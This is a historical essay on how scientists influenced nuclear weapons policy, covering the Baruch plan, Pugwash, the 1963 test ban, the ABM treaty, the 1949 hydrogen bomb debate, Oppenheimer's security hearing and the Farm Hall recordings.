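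Instead, the consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. This was feasible because no country could start a nuclear program without uranium. Countries could still do research and run less dangerous reactors under license. A government caught operating its own uranium mine or enrichment plant would be breaking the rules whatever purpose it claimed, so other countries would have a clear warning. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries so that no country would have a great advantage if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

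One serious weakness of the plan was that it relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel by mixing in other isotopes to make it unsuitable for bombs. Oppenheimer hoped this would make the fuel safe, but the consultants admitted that a capable country could separate the isotopes again, and other scientists soon criticized the plan for this.

The transition also favored the United States, which would reveal its knowledge in stages and could keep making bombs until a later stage that the consultants did not specify. Acheson's committee wanted to protect the American lead while countries negotiated. It estimated that the information needed for the first talks might let a country that would otherwise take five years to build a bomb do it in four.

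### Baruch's changes and the failure at the UN

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy," so he changed the plan. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could block with its Security Council veto. He also left mining to private companies and asked for a survey of Soviet uranium resources as a first step. That survey would have let the United States learn what the Soviets had and abandon the process before giving up anything important.

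Baruch presented his plan on June 14, 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, before any system of control was working. OSTI reports that American officials never considered concessions on their basic proposal. On December 31 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union then opposed it in the Security Council (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

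Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning several causes would each probably have been enough. Any order of steps would have favored one side. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb the Soviet program. Many American officials valued the monopoly and expected it to last for years. Stalin was committed to getting a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Relations were also worsening over Eastern Europe and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would not have saved the plan and that success would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945.

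If they are right, Baruch's changes did little harm, since the original plan would have failed too. But their evidence about Stalin comes mainly from after Hiroshima, so it is weaker evidence against Bohr's 1944 proposal. They also acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet policy than about American policy.

The government had asked scientists to write the plan, so they shaped it far more than they had shaped the decision to use the bomb, but they had no control over what happened next. Oppenheimer had already damaged his standing with Truman in October 1945 by saying that he had blood on his own hands. Truman told Acheson afterward that he never wanted to see Oppenheimer in his office again, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2023). When Truman appointed Baruch, the scientists were unhappy but had no effective response. George Kennan, a leading diplomat, met some of them that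 summer and reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens".

### The Bulletin and Pugwash

After the UN talks failed, the scientists needed other ways to reach the public and each other. Chicago scientists had founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, with Eugene Rabinowitch as an editor. Einstein headed an Emergency Committee that raised money and publicized the danger of nuclear weapons. Nearly all the committee's members had worked in the weapons program, according to Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021).

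Direct contact with Soviet scientists was risky. In 1947 Szilard published a "Letter to Stalin" in the *Bulletin* because a 1799 American law prevented him from sending it without permission. The Justice Department considered prosecuting him anyway.

Regular contact between Soviet and Western scientists began only after Stalin's death. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Einstein issued a manifesto against nuclear war. Bohr declined to sign it because he thought any agreement had to start with a full exchange of information. The manifesto called for a meeting of scientists, which Russell organized with the help of Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944. The meeting took place in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it. The Pugwash conferences that followed brought together scientists from both sides who could explore ideas privately and then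 report to their governments.

Some scientists tried to reach leaders on their own. In October 1960 Szilard left his hospital bed in New York and spent two hours with Khrushchev, discussing disarmament and a hot line between Moscow and Washington. He then moved to Washington to advise the new Kennedy administration but had minimal influence there, according to Bernstein's *Leo Szilard* (1987).

### The test ban

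The campaign to stop nuclear testing grew out of alarm over Castle Bravo's fallout. Linus Pauling, an American chemist with a Nobel Prize, was its best-known scientist. He had turned down Oppenheimer's invitation to lead the chemists at Los Alamos, though he later said he did so because he had other war work, not because he objected to the bomb. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists, a number that later passed 11,000. That year Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs, estimated that each megaton exploded in the air would eventually kill about 10,000 people, largely through radioactive carbon.

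Protest made a test ban attractive to politicians, but they relied on weapons scientists to judge whether the other side would cheat, and the scientists disagreed. In June 1957 Teller and Lawrence told Eisenhower that more testing would produce "clean" bombs with little fallout, which made him less willing to stop testing. After Sputnik he set up a science advisory committee in the White House and began to hear from other scientists. Hans Bethe led a secret study of whether the United States could detect Soviet tests. Its cautiously favorable findings helped persuade Eisenhower to propose a joint technical conference.

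Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958. They agreed that 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, along with some on-site inspections, could detect and identify explosions down to about five kilotons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then began negotiating a treaty, and all three had stopped testing by mid-November.

New data soon showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge cavern could muffle its signal by a factor of as much as 300. Bethe, who wanted a ban, checked the theory, found it correct and had to explain it to the Soviet delegation. Scientists who supported a ban also disagreed about details. Szilard thought that the proposed inspection system would "lead to friction" and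 suggested a reward of $1 million for anyone who reported a violation.

The dispute narrowed to how many inspections each country would allow. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that contacts between scientists changed Soviet policy on inspections. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations to record earthquakes, which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December, Khrushchev took up the idea and also offered two or three inspections a year, which his government had been refusing.

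But informal contact also caused trouble. Khrushchev believed, partly because of a conversation between Kennedy's science adviser and a Soviet scientist, that the United States would accept two or three inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven, and he felt tricked.

The three governments gave up on a complete ban and in August 1963 signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries can detect them from a distance. Eisenhower had suggested something similar in 1959. Sakharov urged the idea on the minister in charge of Soviet weapons in 1962, and the minister told him the leadership was interested. Sakharov's advice may have helped, but the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Khrushchev was quarreling with China and wanted better relations with the West.

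The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China did not sign it and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. It did not stop the development of new weapons. To win the support of his military chiefs, Kennedy promised a vigorous program of underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country can detect a rival's nuclear tests without the rival's help, and they expect AI to be harder to verify. Even with nuclear tests, the test ban's signatories could agree to prohibit only the kinds that were easy to detect.

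### The treaty on missile defenses

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defenses against long-range missiles. The reasoning was that if one country can shoot down some of its rival's missiles, the rival will build more to be sure that enough get through. A country with such defenses might also be more willing to strike first, relying on them to stop the few missiles its rival had left.

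The political scientist Emanuel Adler argues in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) that a small community of American scientists and strategists developed this view around 1960, persuaded their own officials and then spread it to the Soviet Union. Two American physicists presented the argument at a Pugwash conference in 1964. Many Soviet scientists resisted at first, because defending a country seemed plainly better than threatening to destroy another. As late as June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea when President Johnson and his defense secretary put it to him, but his government agreed to talks within a year.

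Evangelista also credits these contacts and explains why they could matter more in Moscow than in Washington. An American scientist could easily find an official who would listen, but many others could then block the idea. A Soviet scientist had far fewer ways to reach officials, but once the top leaders were convinced, the government followed. This fits Sakharov's experience. In 1967 he wrote to the leadership in favor of a moratorium on missile defenses and asked to publish an article on the subject, but they refused.

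The timing also supports a simpler explanation, that Soviet leaders wanted to stop a technology in which they expected to fall behind. The Soviet government announced that it was ready to talk in June 1968, three days after the US Senate voted to go ahead with an American defense system. American scientists also affected support for the American system. In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, another weapons physicist, explained publicly how cheap decoys could defeat a defense, and opposition grew until the Senate came within one vote of stopping the program in 1969. At most, the scientists gave both governments a reason to see a limit on defenses as a gain. They did not create the costs and technical doubts that made the governments ready to listen.

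The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a later agreement reduced the limit to one site. The treaty probably prevented an expensive race in defenses for about thirty years, until President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw. It did much less to limit offensive weapons. An accompanying agreement froze the number of missile launchers, but both countries put several warheads on each missile. The world had about 40,000 nuclear weapons in the late 1960s and about 70,300 in 1986, according to the physicist Mian.

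### What did building the bomb add?

Four scientists who pressed for limits had very different histories with the bomb:

| Scientist | Work on the bomb | Main contribution to the rules | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bethe | Helped build it and remained a government adviser | Secret advice on detecting tests; public case against missile defenses | Other weapons scientists gave the opposite advice |
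| Sakharov | Designed Soviet hydrogen bombs | Private support for a partial test ban | Leaders could ignore him or remove him |
| Rotblat | Left in 1944 | Organized Pugwash | Depended on participants who had their governments' trust |
| Pauling | Never joined | Petition and public protest | Had no part in the technical negotiations |

Bethe's experience with nuclear weapons made the most difference, because it let him do two jobs that Pauling could not have done. Eisenhower needed to know how a small underground explosion would register on distant instruments, and only people with access to secret test data could tell him. Bethe also criticized missile defense, and senators found it hard to dismiss a critic who understood the weapons.

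But Bethe could have become an adviser in 1958 without having joined the wartime crash program. Garwin, who was 17 when the war ended, gained similar authority by working on weapons later. A scientist could also learn a lot from outside the weapons program. In 1955 Rotblat used Japanese measurements of Bravo's fallout to work out that most of the explosion's energy had come from fission, so the bomb was much dirtier than officials had suggested.

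Access was also easy to lose. In 1961 Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note arguing against new tests, and Khrushchev told him in front of other leaders to leave politics to the politicians. When Sakharov's essay on peace and freedom appeared abroad in 1968, the government barred him from secret work. Outsiders faced pressure too. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling and demanded the names of people who had helped collect signatures for his petition, but he refused to give them. He had no security clearance to lose, and in April 1962 he picketed the White House shortly before dining there with other Nobel laureates.

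Opponents of limits used the same kind of access. Teller had as much technical authority as Bethe and used it to delay the test ban and then to testify against it. The participation of weapons scientists as a group therefore didn't clearly favor restraint. It may have taken careful scientists on the inside to answer Teller, but that is a narrower benefit than making the whole program more careful.

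The test ban needed protesters, government advisers and organizers like Rotblat. Protest gave Eisenhower and Kennedy more reason to want a ban, and Bethe and his colleagues gave them more reason to think they could enforce it. Rotblat's conferences connected American and Soviet scientists, but they worked because some of those scientists, such as Bethe's colleagues and senior members of the Soviet Academy, could take ideas back to people in power.

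### The taboo on using nuclear weapons

The most important rule about nuclear weapons, that countries do not use them in war, has held since 1945 but is not in any of these treaties. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, because the United States also held back against opponents who had no nuclear weapons, including North Vietnam and Iraq. She thinks leaders came to see using a nuclear weapon first as something a civilized country does not do. In 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about this attitude and agreed that they would somehow have to destroy it.

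Scientists helped build the norm against using nuclear weapons by explaining what the weapons and their fallout do, but Tannenwald gives much of the credit to others. A worldwide protest movement made it politically risky to use the bomb. Countries without nuclear weapons condemned them at the United Nations, and the Soviet Union encouraged this while its arsenal was weaker than the American one. Some leaders also had moral objections. The day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission, and he told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Each crisis that passed without a nuclear attack made a later attack harder to justify.

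There are reasons to doubt how strong the taboo is. American commanders often saw few suitable targets in Korea and Vietnam, and officials worried about how allies and the Soviet Union would react. *Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, found that many Americans asked about an imagined strike on a terrorist laboratory were willing to use a nuclear weapon if it was more likely to work than a conventional one. The public may object less on principle than Tannenwald suggests, though presidents make the decision and may feel the prohibition more strongly.

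Working on the bomb gave scientists little extra influence over this rule. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki could describe what the weapon did with more authority than any physicist, and Pauling did not need a security clearance for his petition.

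## The hydrogen bomb: when leading scientists advised against building it

In October 1949 the US government asked its leading scientific advisers about building a hydrogen bomb, and they advised against it. Nobody yet knew how to build one, so the government needed scientists to invent it. The episode is the most direct test in this history of whether people at the center of a program can hold it back.

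Physicists had discussed the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super, since 1942. They hoped to use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, which is cheap, so a bomb could be as large as anyone could deliver. A few people at Los Alamos worked on it slowly after the war. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. On October 5 Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an effort comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the atomic bomb. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and Senator Brien McMahon were soon pressing for the same effort. The commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers under Robert Oppenheimer whose technical advice it had almost always taken.

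### The report of October 1949

Eight of the General Advisory Committee's nine members met in Washington at the end of October 1949. The committee wanted more production of bomb material, atomic bombs suited to the battlefield, and continued work on "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient (General Advisory Committee, 1949). It objected only to the Super, and no member would endorse a high-priority program to develop it.

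The members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years, though they warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked. They objected mainly to the destruction it would cause. Its advantage was that it would be at least 100 times as powerful as existing bombs, but a bomb of that size would devastate hundreds of square miles, so nobody could use it against military targets alone.

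The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the weapon. They thought the country could set an example by limiting "the totality of war". If the Soviet Union built a Super anyway and used it, they wrote, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its stock of atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the American commitment to depend on other countries pledging not to develop it. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because the United States would very probably detect any test.

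In December another member, Lee DuBridge, estimated how much the Super would add. The area an explosion destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful destroys 1,000^(2/3), or 100, times the area. But he thought that against a realistic target, about thirty atomic bombs would do as well. Each Super would use the bomb material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take up reactor time that could have supplied four more, so building one would mean giving up eight atomic bombs to get the effect of about thirty. After allowing for the other resources needed, DuBridge thought the Super would destroy only two or three times as much area as atomic bombs made with the same resources.

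Most of the members had only recently turned against the Super. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989) shows that the committee had supported slow work on it since early 1947. On October 21 Oppenheimer wrote that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon, and nine days later he signed the majority's statement. Conant, who had told him that the bomb would be built "over my dead body", seems to have done the most to change his mind. The committee never explained why it had supported slow work but now opposed any work at all, which made its advice easier to attack.

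### The case for building it, and Truman's decision

Teller wrote that if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless". Strauss told President Truman that a government of atheists was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. In the words of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, Lawrence felt there was "nothing to think over". McMahon attacked the moral distinction, asking why only the Super was immoral if 143 atomic bombs could destroy the same 1,000 square miles.

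The commissioners voted three to two against the weapon, but the majority was unsure of its position. Strauss asked Henry Smyth, the physicist who had written the official account of the Manhattan Project, whether the Soviets could build a Super and whether they might try. Smyth wrote "yes" to both, but "I don't know" when Strauss asked whether the United States could then safely go without one.

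Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson to advise him. Lilienthal opposed the bomb and Johnson favored it, so Acheson's view mattered most. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer, an old friend, and came away baffled. He asked an associate how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Fermi and Rabi had proposed seeking a Soviet pledge and had offered a way to check compliance, which would have met part of this objection. But Bundy found no evidence that Acheson studied their proposal.

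On January 31, 1950, the three men met with Truman and recommended going ahead. The meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. On March 10 he secretly approved preparations for mass production, although nobody yet had a workable design. Fear of what Klaus Fuchs had told the Soviets helped persuade him.

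Poor access explains this defeat less well than it explains those of 1945. The opponents were the government's official advisers, they spoke before the weapon existed, and their chairman could talk to the Secretary of State. But their campaign was weak. The members went home after their meeting and kept the report secret, while the bomb's supporters lobbied Congress and the Pentagon. Rabi later regretted this. Truman also barred officials and advising scientists from discussing the subject in public, so the people who knew most were largely absent from the debate. A poll taken around the time of his announcement found 73 percent in favor of the bomb. By March, though, 68 percent wanted to try for international control before going ahead.

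More lobbying by the hydrogen bomb's opponents might not have stopped it. Galison and Bernstein conclude that neither the scientists who supported the bomb nor those who opposed it swayed Truman and Acheson, who acted on their own view of the Soviet Union. But scientists did put the weapon on the agenda, since neither the weapons industry nor the military had pushed hard for it at first.

### Bethe's refusal and return

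Scientists who lost the argument could still refuse to do the work. Hans Bethe was considering returning to Los Alamos full time when Teller visited in October 1949 to recruit him. Bethe then talked at length with the physicist Victor Weisskopf, and they agreed that even if the United States won a war fought with hydrogen bombs, the world afterward would not be one they wanted to preserve. Bethe turned Teller down. In February 1950 he told Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security", but added that he might reconsider if war broke out.

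The refusals made recruiting difficult. Bradbury complained that the coolness of Oppenheimer, Bethe and Weisskopf was putting off the younger physicists they influenced. Richard Feynman declined to join. Julian Schwinger, at Harvard, would not come unless Conant, the university's president, signaled his approval. John Wheeler, who had joined the project, eventually set up a branch at Princeton to "take the work to the men". He asked Feynman to join it, and Feynman refused again.

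But most of the opposition did not last. War broke out in Korea in June 1950, and China entered the war that autumn. Bethe reluctantly agreed to consult on the project but still hoped the hydrogen bomb would prove impossible. Fermi had already begun helping with the calculations after Truman's decision. Wheeler himself had hesitated until Niels Bohr asked him over breakfast whether he imagined Europe would be free of Soviet control without the atomic bomb.

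The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam never refused to work on the hydrogen bomb. He thought it conceited to assume that a weapon could not be built without him. This argument applied poorly to Ulam himself, who turned out to be one of the hardest people on the project to replace.

### Missing people or a missing idea?

By late 1950 the project was in serious trouble. Calculations by Ulam and Fermi indicated that burning deuterium would go out instead of spreading. The estimated need for tritium had grown so much that the commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 to 150 atomic bombs.

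In the old design, a fission bomb was supposed to heat one end of a mass of deuterium and start a burn that spread through the rest. But the hot fuel lost energy faster than fusion supplied it. In early 1951 Ulam and Teller proposed compressing the fuel before igniting it. In their design, the fission bomb sits at one end of a heavy case and the fusion fuel at the other. X-rays from the fission explosion cross the case ahead of the blast and compress the fuel to an extremely high density. Nuclei in dense fuel collide much more often, so the fuel can burn before it cools or flies apart. The design needed little tritium, which was scarce, and a small fission bomb could set off a fusion explosion of almost any size.

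Teller and Ulam reported the idea on March 9, 1951, and the United States tested it less than twenty months later. Bethe and Teller disagreed for years about why the idea had not come sooner. In a 1952 memorandum, Bethe attributed it to inspiration that nobody could have scheduled. He wrote that nearly any other scientist would have given up after the 1950 calculations, so more money and staff would not have helped. Teller called the idea a natural result of earlier work, which more people would have reached sooner. He testified in 1954 that if Oppenheimer had given the project moral support in 1945, the United States might have had the bomb about four years earlier. Galison and Bernstein note the irony that Teller's critics were praising his genius while he was playing it down.

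Bethe's account implies that his own absence did not slow the project, because it lacked an idea rather than people, whereas Teller's implies that the scientists who stayed away slowed it much more than they ever claimed.

The evidence supports Bethe for the period after Truman's decision. Teller, Ulam, Fermi and John von Neumann were all working on the problem by the summer of 1950, and a few more physicists would probably have saved no more than some months. Teller has a better case for the late 1940s, when very few people worked on the Super. A larger group might have discovered sooner that the old design would fail and looked for another. But *Making Light of the Light Elements*, a chapter in a history of the Los Alamos project, identifies computing and nuclear materials as obstacles too. The fast electronic computers needed for such calculations were only beginning to work in the early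 1950s, so four years is probably too high an estimate.

The new idea also ended most of the remaining resistance. Bethe had always said he would help if the Soviets might get the bomb first, and he joined in earnest once the bomb looked feasible. Oppenheimer later called the design "technically sweet", and testified that he could not imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if the scientists who wrote it had known what they knew by early 1951. Refusing to help made the least difference while the project was stuck, and scientists became less willing to refuse just as their skills became most useful.

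### The attempt to postpone the first test

In 1952 Acheson set up a panel to advise him on disarmament. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) show that Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, and the heads of a foundation and a college attended its meeting that May. Bundy was the panel's secretary. The panel went further than Acheson had expected. It wanted to postpone the first full test of a hydrogen bomb, due that autumn, and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test one.

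The proposal drew on what Fermi and Rabi had said in 1949. A country could not be confident that it had the weapon until it had tested it, and its rivals would detect the test. An agreement not to test would therefore need no inspectors on Soviet soil. But the agreement had to come before the first test, because afterward one country would have the weapon and the other would insist on catching up.

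Bush argued for delaying the test to Acheson in person but did not persuade him. The design looked likely to work, the military wanted it, and even Smyth was by then considering how to exploit the test psychologically. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement. His officials considered moving it past the presidential election, but the commission's advisers thought even a short postponement too wasteful. The test took place on November 1, three days before the vote.

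The explosions that followed were of quite different kinds:

| Test | What the device was | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| United States, November 1, 1952 ("Mike") | First test of the Teller-Ulam design, using liquid deuterium; as big as a house and not a usable weapon | About 10 megatons |
| United States, mid-November 1952 ("King") | A very large bomb using fission alone | 0.5 megatons |
| Soviet Union, August 1953 | A fission bomb with layers of fusion fuel; small enough to deliver, but limited in power | About 0.4 megatons |
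| United States, March 1954 (Castle Bravo) | A Teller-Ulam bomb with solid fuel that an aircraft could carry | 15 megatons |
| Soviet Union, November 1955 | The first Soviet bomb on the same principle as the Teller-Ulam design | More than 1 megaton |

The Soviet test of 1953 was less powerful than the American King test, which used no fusion fuel. The first true Soviet hydrogen bomb came about twenty months after Bravo. American officials and newspapers still often treated the 1953 test as proof that the race had been close.

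### Would American restraint have slowed the Soviet Union?

Oppenheimer told the physicist Luis Alvarez in October 1949 that if the United States did not build a hydrogen bomb, the Soviets would not either. According to Bundy, neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave good reasons for thinking so. Soviet work had already begun. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* recounts that in June 1948 the Soviet government assigned the physicist Igor Tamm to help study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. That was nineteen months before Truman's decision and more than a year before the first Soviet atomic test. Tamm's group included Andrei Sakharov.

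Sakharov later rejected Oppenheimer's hope, writing in his memoirs that Stalin and his secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, already understood what the weapon could do and would not have given it up. In his view, they would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on either way. Sakharov was a junior theorist at the time and wrote this decades later, so this was his own judgment rather than a report of what Stalin said. But he came to know the program's leaders well, and by the time he wrote he had good reason to wish that restraint had worked. His judgment fits what historians think about Stalin and the atomic bomb.

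Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought restraint would have been safe even if Stalin had ignored it. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he imagined that the United States gave up the Super in 1950 but kept improving its fission bombs. It would still have had King, a large fission bomb, by November 1952, so the Soviet test of August 1953 would only have matched the size of the largest American explosion. That test would have set off an American crash program. If the program had taken as long as the real one did after Truman's decision, the United States would have tested its own hydrogen bomb around April 1956. York thought better computers and more advanced theory might have made a test possible as early as September 1955.

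In York's worst case, the Soviets test a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they really did, and the Americans follow about five months later. York argued that such a gap would hardly have mattered, because deploying a new weapon in numbers takes years and the United States had a large stock of fission bombs. He thought it more likely that the Soviets would have needed until 1957 or 1958. They would not have learned from Mike that a much better design existed, and they would not have had its fallout, which may have given them clues to how the design worked.

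York's worst case assumes that the Soviet bomb test of August 1953 would have warned the United States. If the Soviets had skipped that bomb and gone straight to a true hydrogen bomb, the American program might have started more than two years later. His likelier case assumes that Mike helped Soviet designers, which historians have not settled. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* asks how the Soviets arrived at their version of the Teller-Ulam design so quickly, and notes that declassified documents show Fuchs was more closely involved with hydrogen bomb work than historians had realized. If the crucial hint came from Fuchs, the Soviets had it before 1950 and would still have had it if the United States had held back.

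Galison and Bernstein observe that the Soviet test of 1955 supported Oppenheimer and Conant's 1949 belief that the United States was ahead. This makes Strauss's fear look exaggerated, though Galison and Bernstein do not pursue York's alternative history. Bundy agreed with York about the technology but not about the politics. He thought that no president could have survived a decision to hold back alone if the Soviets had then seemed to pull ahead, and that Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given.

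Bundy complained that Truman never heard the third option, a ban on thermonuclear tests of the kind Fermi and Rabi had in mind. The United States had just detected the Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory, and the test ban that governments signed in 1963 relied on the same kind of monitoring. Both sides could have continued theoretical work, which would have limited the damage if one side cheated. An important condition in Fudenberg and Koh's model of stopping a race is that each side can see whether the other has stopped. A test ban would have met this condition imperfectly, because a cheater could have prepared in secret until the day of its test.

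Stalin might well have refused, and Bundy did not claim otherwise. A refusal would have done the United States little harm, since it could have continued its calculations while it waited for an answer. An agreement probably had its best chance after Stalin's death in March 1953. York hoped that a delay might have postponed the decision until Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, since both were more interested in arms control, but he put the chance of success at much less than even. American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet program, but it could have delayed the world's first true hydrogen bomb by several years. The military risk of such a delay, which no one could have measured in 1950, looks small in hindsight.

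### What dissent cost Oppenheimer

Supporters of the bomb came to believe that Oppenheimer was still obstructing it after Truman's decision. In the spring of 1952 several chemists wrote to Truman asking him not to reappoint Oppenheimer to the advisory committee, and Teller told the FBI he hoped Oppenheimer would lose all his military advisory posts. Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge expire that summer.

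Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in July 1953 and sent for Oppenheimer's security files soon after the Soviet test in August. In November William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, wrote that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, citing in part his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and held a hearing in April and May 1954. Besides his opposition to the bomb, the issues included his many communist friends before the war and his lies to security officers in 1943, which he admitted. The government had known about both the friendships and the lies for years and had still trusted him with its secrets.

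All eight witnesses who testified against Oppenheimer had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Teller did not call him disloyal, but said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understood better". Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing board, dismissed as irrelevant the charge that Oppenheimer had opposed the bomb. But he also wrote that an adviser in this field must sincerely believe the country needs the strongest possible offensive weapons. In late June the commission confirmed the loss of Oppenheimer's clearance. Smyth was the only commissioner to vote for him.

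Other dissenters fared better than Oppenheimer. Rabi had condemned the weapon in stronger language than Oppenheimer's group used, yet he succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee. Bethe kept his clearance and later advised Eisenhower on the test ban. But both had worked on the hydrogen bomb by then, and neither had Oppenheimer's political past or his enemies in the Air Force. Teller also suffered, as many physicists shunned him for his testimony. In 2022, fifty-five years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary canceled the 1954 decision. In a statement quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *Sakharov and Oppenheimer*, she criticized the unfairness of the process and affirmed his loyalty.

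## Physicists who left, refused or were said to have held back

Hans Bethe refused to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 but was working on it within two years. Other physicists stayed away from nuclear weapons for good, or claimed afterward that they had quietly held a program back. How much these physicists slowed a program depends on how much of the necessary talent they made up and whether others could replace them. A country also gains little safety from a pause that its rivals ignore or never notice.

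### Did German physicists keep the bomb from Hitler?

The boldest claim of this kind is that Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues deliberately denied Hitler an atomic bomb. If they did, a few dozen people, just by holding back their effort, prevented what the Allied physicists feared most.

The journalist Robert Jungk popularized the story that German physicists had held back in *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns*, first published in German in 1956. He wrote that they had followed their consciences under a dictatorship, while their colleagues in the democracies had built the bomb. Thomas Powers went further in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), concluding that Heisenberg had not just stood aside and let the German project die but had "killed it." *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) contrasts this with the view of the historian Paul Lawrence Rose,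 who was sure that Heisenberg would have built a bomb if he could have.

Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, defend a newer version of the claim, that the scientists, and even the army's weapons office, avoided progress so that politicians would not become interested in a bomb. Fewer than 100 people worked on the project, spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities, and about three-quarters of their effort went into basic science. No graduate engineer took part. The group that carried out Heisenberg's reactor experiments in Leipzig consisted of a physicist, his wife (a lawyer) and a technician. The scientists' reports to the army never asked for more money, staff or equipment.

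The project was small and unambitious, but it would have looked much the same if its leaders had expected no bomb during the war. Its size therefore can't show that anyone was holding back, and the case for deliberate refusal depends on what the physicists said and did.

### The Farm Hall recordings

From July 1945 to January 1946 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house with hidden microphones. On the evening of August 6 the scientists learned about Hiroshima. According to the *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* (German History in Documents and Images), Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's younger colleague, suggested that they had not built a bomb because the physicists had not wanted to, "on principle". Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of fission, replied, "I don't believe that but I am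 thankful we didn't succeed."

Weizsäcker undercut his own explanation that evening by adding that they had all been convinced nobody could finish a bomb during the war, which would have left them with no bomb to withhold. Erich Bagge reminded him of a meeting in September 1939 at which several leading physicists had insisted that the work must be done. Weizsäcker answered that half the people there had been against it. Paul Harteck put the share at a third of those who understood the subject. Some of the physicists probably did have misgivings in 1939, but the work went ahead.

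Heisenberg's own remarks point both ways on whether he held back. He said he had been glad at heart that they were working on a reactor and not a bomb, and that they would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 workers. But he also recalled that they had obtained their first large funds that spring by convincing the education minister, Bernhard Rust, that they had "absolutely definite proof that it could be done". He is unlikely to have done this if he was trying to stop the project. Bagge suggested a less noble reason for caution. If the government had spent ten billion marks and got nothing, he said, "all physicists would have had their heads cut off."

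The recordings need careful handling. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, points out that the German originals are apparently lost and that the scientists may have known someone was listening. They were also working out what to tell their countrymen, the rest of the world and themselves, so their awkward admissions are better evidence than their claims of principle. Max von Laue, who was at Farm Hall but had not worked on the uranium project, wrote in 1959 that the group had developed its version of events over the following days, in discussions that Weizsäcker led. He did not remember anyone raising an ethical argument.

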